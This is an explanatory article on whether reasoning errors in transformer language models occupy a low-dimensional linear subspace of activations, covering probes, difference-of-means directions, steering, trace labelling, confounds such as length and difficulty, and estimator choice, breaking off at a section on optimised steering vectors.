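# Whether reasoning errors occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace of transformer activations

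## What the claim says and the background it needs

A language model that writes out its reasoning can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it chooses each word partly at random. Researchers ask what differs inside the model between the two attempts. One answer is that the model's internal state during a failed attempt differs from its state during a successful one along a few fixed directions, and that these directions are much the same from problem to problem.

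*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle in which the player must reach 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, using the four operations of arithmetic and each number at most once. Suppose the same model makes two attempts from the same prompt, one ending with (10 × 50) − 75 = 425 and the other with (6 × 75) − 10 = 440. Its internal states would differ between the attempts even if both answers were correct, because it has written different text in each. The important question is whether the difference follows a pattern that recurs in other puzzles.

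### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Both add their results to the list. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention part of a layer as

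$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. For head $h$, the matrix $P$ shrinks the stream to a smaller vector, $\mathrm{Att}$ mixes in information from other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back to full size. The attention-head output is the vector before $Q$ acts on it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each head's output has 128 numbers per token. An activation is any such vector at one token position in one part of the network. A 500-token trace (the full text of one attempt) therefore has more than half a million head outputs to search for a sign of error.

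An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $u$ of length 1 in that space. For example, if $h = (3, 4, 2)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the dot product $u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$ is the extent of $h$ along $u$. The orthogonal projection of $h$ onto $u$ is $5u = (3, 4, 0)$, and subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, which has no component along $u$. Researchers call this subtraction concept erasure when they use it to remove a property from the activations. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. If the rows of a matrix $B$ are $k$ perpendicular unit directions, the projection of $h$ onto the subspace they span is $B^\top B h$. The subspace is low-dimensional if $k$ is much smaller than $d$, such as a handful of directions when $d$ is 128 or 4,096.

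Researchers look for error in this space by averaging the activations over incorrect traces and subtracting the average over correct ones, which gives a difference vector. They usually do this within a single problem on which the model has produced both kinds of trace (a mixed-outcome problem). An error direction is a direction along which incorrect traces are found to differ from correct ones, and a few such directions span an error subspace.

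A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two incorrect traces score 0.9 and 0.6 and two correct ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the incorrect trace scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the experimenter changes the activations while the model generates text, most simply by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha u$ for some strength $\alpha$, and observes what the model then writes.

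### Where the idea comes from

The expectation that a property like "this reasoning has gone wrong" might have a direction in a transformer's activations rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. An early sign came from word vectors in 2013, when subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

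The survey is sceptical of the hypothesis those papers assume. The strong version, that every feature has a linear direction, has counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Hardly anything could refute the weaker version, that only some features do. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable version must name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. Likewise, a claim about "the error direction" means little unless it specifies the model, the head or layer, and the problems.

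The methods come from research on how models represent truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) paired each yes-or-no question with both answers, so that exactly one statement in each pair was true. They then searched without labels for a direction whose scores convert to confident probabilities that sum to one within each pair. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. Li, Patel and colleagues used labels to fit a separate probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B on questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes for many heads were no more accurate than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. A second probe at right angles to the first still beat chance, so the signal occupied more than one dimension. Shifting the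 activations of selected heads along such directions raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a related model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned this pairing of reading and control into a general programme covering honesty, emotion and harmfulness, among other topics. In the same month, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) showed that plain statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" separate into true and false along the main axes of variation in the larger LLaMA-2 models, and that the relevant states are located over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation. Two years later, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offered a possible reason. It trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear alongside other true ones, and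 false alongside false. Telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next, and the model learned to separate them linearly. This explains how a model could come to track the reliability of a text, but it does not obviously explain why a model would represent its own arithmetic errors.

### Five claims in one

*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) carried the idea over to reasoning, with a proposal to flag a token as an error when the activation there falls far from certain low-dimensional spaces. The fullest statement is more recent: Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, whose method goes by the name MAGS, hypothesise that errors appear as drift in "a low-dimensional subspace of individual attention heads' output space". A sentence of that kind contains several claims, and the evidence for one is often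 presented as if it covered the others:

- Decodability: a linear probe can tell incorrect from correct traces on problems that played no part in fitting it.
- Low rank: the difference vectors of many problems lie mostly within the span of a few directions.
- Localisation: a few heads, layers or moments in the trace carry the difference.
- Specificity: the directions track error itself and not something that tends to accompany it, such as the difficulty of the problem or the length of the trace.
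- Causality: changing activations along these directions changes whether the model reasons correctly.

Reasoning errors can be linearly decodable without occupying a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose a model can make a thousand kinds of error, and each kind raises a different coordinate of the activation by 1. A probe that sums all the coordinates scores every faulty trace one point higher than a sound one, and if the sum varies little otherwise, the probe separates them almost perfectly. Yet the thousand difference vectors are perpendicular to one another, so no low-dimensional subspace contains them. A linear probe has a single weight vector by construction, so its success is not evidence that the difference between faulty and sound traces is one-dimensional.

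The difference could also lie along exactly one direction of the residual stream without coming from any particular part of the model. If each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B contributes about a thousandth of the total shift, the sum has rank one, but a head-by-head search finds no head that stands out.

Even if the search finds one head that separates incorrect traces from correct ones very well, that head may be tracking something that only correlates with error. Incorrect traces may be longer, for example, because a model often generates further attempts after a mistake, and a head whose output grows with position would then separate the two groups. Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem with truth, which can correlate with plausibility. For their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, but for the same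 statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did well on some true-or-false datasets and worse than chance on others where plausibility and truth diverge. Reasoning errors have many correlates, and a direction that tracks one of them can look faultless until it is tested on data where the correlation doesn't hold.

A direction that tracks only error may still have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the later layers use only the first to choose the next token, while the second accurately indicates whether a mistake has occurred. A probe on the second number would identify mistakes perfectly, but changing that number would not change the answer. Lee and colleagues describe this as the gap between forming a representation and using it.

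Real models show a milder form of the gap. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, scored 0.13, while the difference between the two class means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The gap can be wider for reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues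 detected correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace but got no consistent improvement from steering.

However, one of the five can hold without those before it. In the same experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the mean-difference direction for likely versus unlikely text scored 0.70 when used to make the model treat false statements as true, although it detects truth poorly. The direction therefore affected behaviour without being specific to truth. Likewise, an intervention that raises accuracy does not prove that its direction represents error.

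### From a statement to a trace

Nearly all research on how models represent truth uses single short statements that are true or false as a whole and have an obvious place to read the activations. A reasoning trace has no such place, because it may be sound for forty steps, fail at the next, and recover ten steps later.

Nwadike and colleagues deal with this by giving each position two labels. One records whether the final answer is correct, and the other records whether legal moves can still reach the target from the current state without backtracking. The two labels differ in the attempt that ended at 440. After (6 × 75) − 10, the player still holds 3, 10 and 50, and 440 − 3 × (50 ÷ 10) is 425. The attempt failed because it stopped while the target was still reachable. Nwadike and colleagues give 6 × 75 as an example of a move that only backtracking can repair, but this calculation disproves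 that. If the model had added 50 to 440, leaving 3, 10 and 490, no legal continuation would have reached 425.

A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. *Faith and Fate* (2023) breaks multi-step problems into graphs of single computations and distinguishes three kinds of error. In a local error, a step goes wrong on correct inputs. In a propagation error, a correct step receives a wrong input. In a restoration error, a faulty computation yields the right value. In multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the graph. Researchers who sort traces by final answer alone can therefore label much faulty reasoning as correct.

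Averaging activations over a whole trace can also obscure an error. If an error shifts the activation by 10 units, but only over the last 20 tokens of a 200-token trace, the mean shifts by 1 unit. And once the trace contains a wrong number, every later token is conditioned on it, so a clear separation near the end may be a consequence of the error and reveal little about its origin. This matters for findings like the one in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026), where successful and failed traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, overlapped at some stages and separated mainly in the middle and later ones.

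### The rival picture

It is quite possible that reasoning errors have no compact representation. Solving a problem takes many separate computations, such as recalling a formula, copying a number, carrying a digit and tracking which cases remain, and each can fail in its own way. A misread question and a dropped minus sign may have nothing in common inside the network. In that case, "incorrect" would describe how the trace ended, not any state the model was in.

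*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a quantitative account that fits this view. It compares the real model with an idealised one that makes no errors, and assumes that a wrong token appears when the difference between the vectors the two would produce crosses a threshold. With further assumptions about how that difference is distributed and how it grows with task complexity, the paper derives a formula for errors and tests it on 3 models and 8 tasks from a narrow class, using about 200,000 prompts. The account explains errors by the size of the difference and does not require failures to share a direction, though it does not rule this out.

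"Diffuse" activity, spread over many neurons, can still be low-dimensional, because a single direction can draw on every neuron at once. Zou and colleagues search for such directions while treating cognition as patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. They also point out that some networks keep working after entire layers are removed. Both observations suggest that no single part is indispensable, but they are compatible with a low-dimensional subspace. The rival picture requires difference vectors from different problems to have little in common, so that the number of directions keeps growing as researchers add new kinds of problem.

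An intermediate possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on probes. Failures might begin in many unrelated ways but lead to one common after-effect, such as a drop in the model's confidence about its next token. A probe would easily find that after-effect, which could well have rank one. Steering against it would make the model sound more confident without correcting the original error, for instance a dropped minus sign.

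## Collecting correct and incorrect traces to contrast

The search for an error direction starts with a collection of graded traces, and the way researchers collect them determines which differences can show up in the activations. The procedure that Li and colleagues use for MAGS is typical. They take problems from a training set, let the model attempt each one up to eight times, and grade every trace by its final answer. They keep only the mixed-outcome problems and compute a difference vector for each attention head, pooling over all tokens:

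$$\delta_i = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_i^-}\sum_{t=1}^{L_\tau} a_t^{(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_i^-} L_\tau} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_i^+}\sum_{t=1}^{L_\tau} a_t^{(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_i^+} L_\tau}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference vector for problem $i$, $\mathcal{T}_i^-$ and $\mathcal{T}_i^+$ are its incorrect and correct traces, $L_\tau$ is the number of tokens in trace $\tau$, and $a_t^{(\tau)}$ is the head's output at token $t$. Because the sums run over tokens, longer traces get more weight. If a problem has two incorrect traces, one with 200 tokens and one with 800, the longer one gets 80% of the weight in their average.

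### What the labels measure

Grading by final answer is easy to automate, since a program can compare a number with the reference or run code against tests. But the result can depend on how much text the model may write. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. Under a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished solutions, so a probe trained on such labels could score well by detecting traces that were cut off by the limit.

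Human experts can instead mark the first wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts do this for 3,400 solutions to maths problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a mistake in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The work is slow and the experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, and so discarded about 30% of the solutions. They asked only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. For example, if a solution has x = 2 where the right value is 3, but the algebra that follows is valid, it is unclear whether those later steps count as errors.

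Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, label every step after the first error as incorrect. Within a trace, incorrect steps therefore always come later than correct ones, so anything that changes with position will separate the two.

Nwadike and colleagues can label exactly whether the target in their arithmetic puzzle, ChainSearch, can still be reached. An ordinary maths solution has too many possible continuations to list, so researchers cut a trace at some point, sample $N$ continuations from the text before the cut (the prefix), and count the number $K$ that end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn this count into a label. The soft label is the fraction $K/N$, and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

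Both hard and soft labels are noisy when $N$ is small. If the true success rate is 0.5 and $N = 8$, the soft label has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 8} \approx 0.18$. If only one in ten continuations from a prefix succeeds, the prefix gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends treating the result as a count of successes, not as the success probability.

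More samples would reduce the noise, but as *SCAN* (2025) points out, the success rate measures the potential of the model that writes the continuations, not whether the step is right. A strong model may correct a faulty step, which gives that step a good label, while a weak model may fail from a sound one. The success rate still contains information that the final answer lacks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort failed traces into those that were never recoverable, those that became unrecoverable partway, and those that another attempt could still have rescued.

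### What subtraction within a problem cancels

The reason for comparing traces of the same problem is easiest to see in a simple model. Let $\bar a_{i\tau}$ be the average activation over trace $\tau$ of problem $i$, and suppose that

$$\bar a_{i\tau} = p_i + y_\tau e + \varepsilon_{i\tau}$$

where $p_i$ is the effect of the problem, $e$ is the effect of error, $y_\tau$ is 1 for an incorrect trace and 0 for a correct one, and $\varepsilon_{i\tau}$ is noise. If each trace has equal weight, subtracting the correct mean from the incorrect mean gives

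$$\delta_i = e + \bar\varepsilon_i^{\,-} - \bar\varepsilon_i^{\,+}$$

and $p_i$ is gone.

In a two-dimensional example without noise, problem A has the effect (10, 0), problem B has (−6, 0), and an error adds (0, 2). The model fails A in seven of eight traces and B in one of eight. Within each problem, the difference between the incorrect and correct averages is (0, 2), the true effect of the error. Without pairing, the eight incorrect traces average (8, 2) and the eight correct ones average (−4, 0), a difference of (12, 2). Most of that difference comes from A being harder than B.

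A probe trained across problems may detect hard problems rather than errors. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an AUROC of about 0.95 for a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They then sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores within the 18 problems that had both correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are roughly normal. For the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family, the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the probe's performance came from recognising hard problems.

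Li and colleagues state that their construction leaves "only the error-specific signal". That would follow from the equation above, but the equation assumes that traces of the same problem differ only in error and noise. Suppose they also differ in length, with 300 tokens in correct traces and 500 in incorrect ones, and that activations drift by 0.01 per token along some axis. The average token position is then about 150 in a correct trace and 250 in an incorrect one, so the pooled means on that axis are about 1.5 and 2.5. The difference vector has a component of about 1.0 on that axis that is unrelated to error. The same shift would appear in every problem with similar trace lengths. It would be low-dimensional and carry over to new problems, as a real error direction should.

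Correct and incorrect traces can differ in more than length. If the correct traces of a problem factorise an equation and the incorrect ones try values by hand, $\delta_i$ contains the difference between those methods. The effect of error may also vary between problems, so subtraction would give a separate $e_i$ for each. The question is whether these $e_i$ lie in a common subspace.

The difference in length between correct and incorrect traces depends on the task. In ProcessBench, solutions with an error averaged 8.6 steps on Omni-MATH and correct ones averaged 7.4, but on GSM8K the averages were 5.3 and 5.1. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that, in programming, mathematics and logic, raw measures of how activations move during a trace mix the effects of difficulty with the mechanical effects of longer text. It concluded that researchers must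 correct for length.

Each way of correcting for trace length has a drawback. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) rescales each trace to relative positions, so that the midpoints of short and long traces line up. In the drift example this would not help, because it would still compare token 150 with token 250. Comparing only the first 300 tokens of each trace would remove the drift, but it might compare the end of one solution with the middle of another. Matching correct and incorrect traces of nearly equal length avoids both problems, but it discards data, and if some mistakes make traces longer, it favors the mistakes that don't.

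### Where to read the activations

Averaging over all tokens, as MAGS does, doesn't require deciding where the error is. But it dilutes short-lived signals, picks up drift, and reflects which words a trace uses.

Reading only the last token avoids the averaging. The model has attended to the whole trace by that position, so the activation there could summarize it. But the last token usually comes after the answer. Kirin first tried to avoid this on a set of logic puzzles by cutting each trace just before its final-answer line, but an audit showed that 871 of 1,557 answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. A probe at that point may be measuring whether a stated answer is correct rather than predicting whether the answer will be correct. Kirin's later tests read only the first 48 tokens, and only from traces that had not yet stated an answer. The fixed window also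 removes differences in length.

Using step boundaries to compare traces is a compromise, because someone must decide what counts as a step, and the fourth step of one solution may not serve the same purpose as the fourth step of another. Alvarez and Baheri average the activations across the tokens in each step, which gives one vector per step that they can match to first-error labels. Other researchers read the activation at the blank line that ends a step, where the token is the same in every trace.

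There is little evidence that one of these choices is best. On 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step, 0.800 from the last token, and 0.827 from averaging the probe's scores over all steps. These results don't establish a ranking, because the 95% interval for the first step (0.634 to 0.840) includes the other two scores.

### Which problems survive the filter

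If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, eight attempts will include both correct and incorrect traces with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 0.99 for $p = 0.5$, but 0.34 for $p = 0.05$ or 0.95, and 0.15 for $p = 0.02$ or 0.98. Requiring both outcomes therefore keeps nearly all problems of medium difficulty and few that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. With five attempts per problem, Yuan and colleagues kept between 13 and 24 of their 50 problems, depending on the model.

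Keeping only problems with mixed outcomes may discard the typical failures. In the hard maths problems that Subhnil and colleagues used, more than half of the incorrect traces were never recoverable, even from the bare question. Difference vectors from mixed-outcome problems provide little information about such failures, since they compare attempts at problems the model can solve. The selection also removes most of the rare errors on easy problems. Li and colleagues also test their detector on mixed-outcome problems, so their results do not measure how it behaves on problems the model cannot solve.

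The filter can also make the length problem worse. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that reasoning length was barely related to accuracy on easy questions or on the hardest ones. On partially solvable questions, which are the ones the filter keeps, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of correct answers and fell at shorter and longer lengths.

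Problems that barely pass the filter, with few correct or few incorrect traces, also give noisier difference vectors. If the noise in each trace has variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, a problem with four correct and four incorrect traces has a difference vector with noise variance $\sigma^2(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5\sigma^2$. With one correct trace and seven incorrect ones, the variance is about $1.14\sigma^2$.

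### Controls

All traces of a problem should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe can learn that the model usually gets a particular problem wrong, and score well on the test set without detecting an error in any trace. Kirin reports that this kind of leakage helped inflate the results of an earlier paper on the same model. MAGS holds out 30% of its problems entirely.

A probe trained on data split by problem can still learn what hard problems look like in general. To measure this, Kirin compared the probe with a baseline that used six facts about each logic question, such as the required proof depth, and the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline included zero. Comparing two answers to the same question controls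 for question difficulty, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs.

Even in that result, the probe may have detected how soon a trace would state its answer rather than whether it contained an error. In most pairs, the incorrect trace went on to state its answer earlier than the correct one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the correct answer in 76% of the pairs with this pattern and in 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, with 75% on the held-out pairs.

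A model's activations are a function of the text it has processed, so anything a probe finds could in principle be recovered from the text too. A text-only baseline shows only what a particular classifier can extract, and a weak classifier makes the activations look more informative than they are. Yuan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.59 for a word-frequency classifier on the first step of a trace and 0.79 for their probe, and concluded that the model conceals what it knows. Subhnil and colleagues gave a stronger classifier eleven features of the whole trace, including how often it backtracks, and it reached 0.77 to 0.78, against 0.81 for their probe. The two experiments differ in model and in the amount of text, but the comparison suggests that a stronger text classifier would close part of the gap that Yuan and colleagues report.

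Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. For difference vectors, this means randomly reassigning "correct" and "incorrect" among the traces of each problem, then rerunning every later stage. This includes the choice of heads, because the best of many useless heads can score well by chance. With 20 incorrect and 20 correct test traces, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of 1,024 independent useless heads would reach about 0.8 on average. Shuffling can also expose unanticipated problems. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, and the probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. Kirin found no explanation and therefore compared each real probe with its shuffled counterpart instead of with chance.

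### Errors that researchers insert

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by writing the errors themselves. They then know where each error occurs and can keep the correct and incorrect versions identical up to that point. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic word problems of two to four steps from templates, with a program computing every intermediate result. They then replaced a worked step with one containing one of five types of error: a result off by one, a wrong operator, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, or a percentage taken from the wrong base. In the main comparison, the two versions of a problem differ only in the answer given for the first step.

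Goel and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to distinguish corrupted traces from clean ones. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups, which used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They still detected a type of error left out of training with an AUROC above 0.91. But when the same probes were used to predict which injected errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance level.

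The gap shows that a model's activations can encode the presence of a wrong number in its context without the strength of that signal predicting the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about failure, because the probes were trained to detect corruption rather than to predict outcomes. The models also solved at most 31% of the clean problems, so there were few right answers for an injected error to turn wrong.

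Detection scores from activations averaged over all tokens need some caution. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B already scored about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where each vector is just the code for a token, so it must have been using the mix of tokens in the text. Goel and colleagues suggest that the average includes tokens the network processed after the error, but this cannot explain the score at the embedding layer, because the network has not yet processed anything there. Last-token activations do not have this flaw, because they scored exactly 0.5 at the embedding layer and rose by about 0.4 after a single layer.

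Injected errors also differ from natural ones in how likely the model is to produce them. When a model makes a mistake, it has usually assigned the wrong token a fair probability, but it might hardly ever write a number that someone else inserted. A probe may then respond to the token's improbability rather than to the error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide evidence for this. They altered the partial reasoning of nine models in seven ways, some harmful (a wrong step, an invented theorem) and some harmless (a correct step by another model, a paraphrase). For each alteration, they trained linear classifiers on the last token's residual stream to tell 600 altered traces from 600 intact ones.

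The classifier detected paraphrases more easily than most of the other changes, with an accuracy of up to 0.996 in later layers, even though paraphrases kept the meaning, so it was plainly not detecting mistakes. Paraphrases may have been easier to detect partly because they rewrote the whole trace so far, while the other alterations affected a single step.

Tampering also did not usually lead to wrong answers. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved. After one wrong step in a logic problem, eight of the nine still answered correctly at least 94% of the time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. A direction that separates tampered from intact traces in these data is therefore separating two groups that both mostly end in the correct answer.

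## Estimating a single error direction

The activations from a set of graded traces fall into two groups, one from incorrect traces and one from correct traces. Researchers have several ways to summarize the difference between the groups as a single vector, and these methods can produce different vectors even with unlimited data.

The simplest error direction is the difference vector, also called the difference of means: $\delta = \mu^- - \mu^+$, where $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ are the average activations over incorrect and correct traces. Some detectors use it implicitly. CLUE, a method that *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes, judges a new trace by comparing its activations with the centres of past successes and past failures. If the comparison uses ordinary distance, then

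$$\lVert h-\mu^+\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu^-\rVert^2 = 2\,\delta\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

so asking which centre is closer amounts to running a linear probe with weight vector $\delta$.

### The best direction for telling traces apart

A probe that scores traces by $w \cdot h$ gives incorrect traces a score that is higher by $w \cdot \delta$ on average. Scores also vary among traces of the same kind, with variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which records how far activations stray from the mean of their own group and which coordinates stray together. For simplicity, assume it is the same for both groups. If the scores follow normal distributions, the difference between the scores of a random incorrect trace and a random correct one has mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$, and therefore

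$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Among vectors of a given length, the difference of means makes the numerator as large as possible but ignores the denominator. Setting the derivative of the whole fraction to zero shows that $\Sigma w$ must be proportional to $\delta$, which gives

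$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the components of $\delta$ in directions where traces of the same kind vary a lot. The result points the same way as $\delta$ if the variance is equal in every direction.

Logistic regression models the probability of error as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

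$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-t_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

with $t_i = 1$ for an incorrect trace and $-1$ for a correct one. The last term, whose strength is $\lambda$, penalises large weights. Under the normal model above, the log-odds of error are exactly linear in $h$ with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so unpenalised logistic regression approaches the LDA direction as the data grow. On data with other shapes the two can part ways, because logistic regression depends mostly on traces near the boundary between the groups, while LDA uses only means and covariances.

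### A worked comparison

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the class means differ by $\delta = (1, 1)$, and within each class the coordinates vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25. Scoring along the difference of means, $w = \delta$, gives $w\cdot\delta = 2$ and a within-class variance of $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{8.5}) \approx 0.75$.

The discriminant direction is $(1/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)$. This gives $w\cdot\delta = 4.25$, the variance is $0.0625\times 4 + 16\times 0.25 = 4.25$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(4.25/\sqrt{8.5}) \approx 0.93$. The cosine between the two directions is $4.25/(\sqrt{2}\times 4.008) \approx 0.75$, an angle of about 41 degrees. Both coordinates shift by the same amount when the model errs, but the second is much less noisy, so a good linear probe puts almost all its weight on the second.

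For steering, by contrast, subtracting (1, 1) from every incorrect activation puts the two clouds exactly on top of each other. Moving along the discriminant direction until the average scores match subtracts only about (0.07, 1.06), which leaves 93% of the shift in the first coordinate. If later layers depend on that coordinate, the intervention has done little to correct the error. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark could steer truth judgements much better with the difference of means than with logistic regression. The difference of means still need not be a causal direction, since later layers may ignore both coordinates.

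Penalties add intermediate answers. The usual regularised version of LDA is $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example it moves from the discriminant direction to the difference of means as $\lambda$ grows:

| $\lambda$ | Direction, up to scale | AUROC | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 16) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
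| 10 | (1, 1.37) | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| unlimited | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression has the same limit. Under a very strong penalty, the weights are close to zero and every trace gets almost the same predicted probability, so the gradient of the log-likelihood, and therefore $w$, is nearly proportional to $\delta$. Two researchers with the same activations and type of probe can thus report different error directions if they choose different penalties.

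The direction that best detects an error may differ from the direction in which the error moved the activations, so a reported error direction is incomplete without the name of the estimator. The choice of data also matters. $\Sigma$ includes variation between problems if researchers pool traces across problems, but not if they compare traces within each problem, and this changes the discriminant direction.

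The estimated direction also depended on the label in ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. For attention heads, the mean-difference vectors for "the target is still reachable" and "the final answer is correct" had a cosine of about 0.5. Mean-difference vectors for the final answer were also more consistent across positions in the trace than probe weights were. One would expect this if probe weights depend on noise that varies by position, though Nwadike and colleagues did not test this explanation.

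Subhnil and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between probes that were small transformers rather than single directions. They compared failed traces that had become unrecoverable partway through with failed traces that another attempt could still have rescued. A probe trained on final answers predicted higher correctness for the unrecoverable trace in 76% of pairs. Another probe, which read the same layers but was trained partly on the success rates of sampled continuations, did so in 40%. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal, but either ranking could be read from the activations.

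### Optimising a vector for correct answers

Nwadike and colleagues also built a direction without comparing incorrect and correct traces at all. They froze the model, added a vector $v$ to the activation at one position in one component, and adjusted $v$ by gradient descent to raise the probability of a correct final answer:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_v \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(M(h_i+v),\,a_i\big)$$

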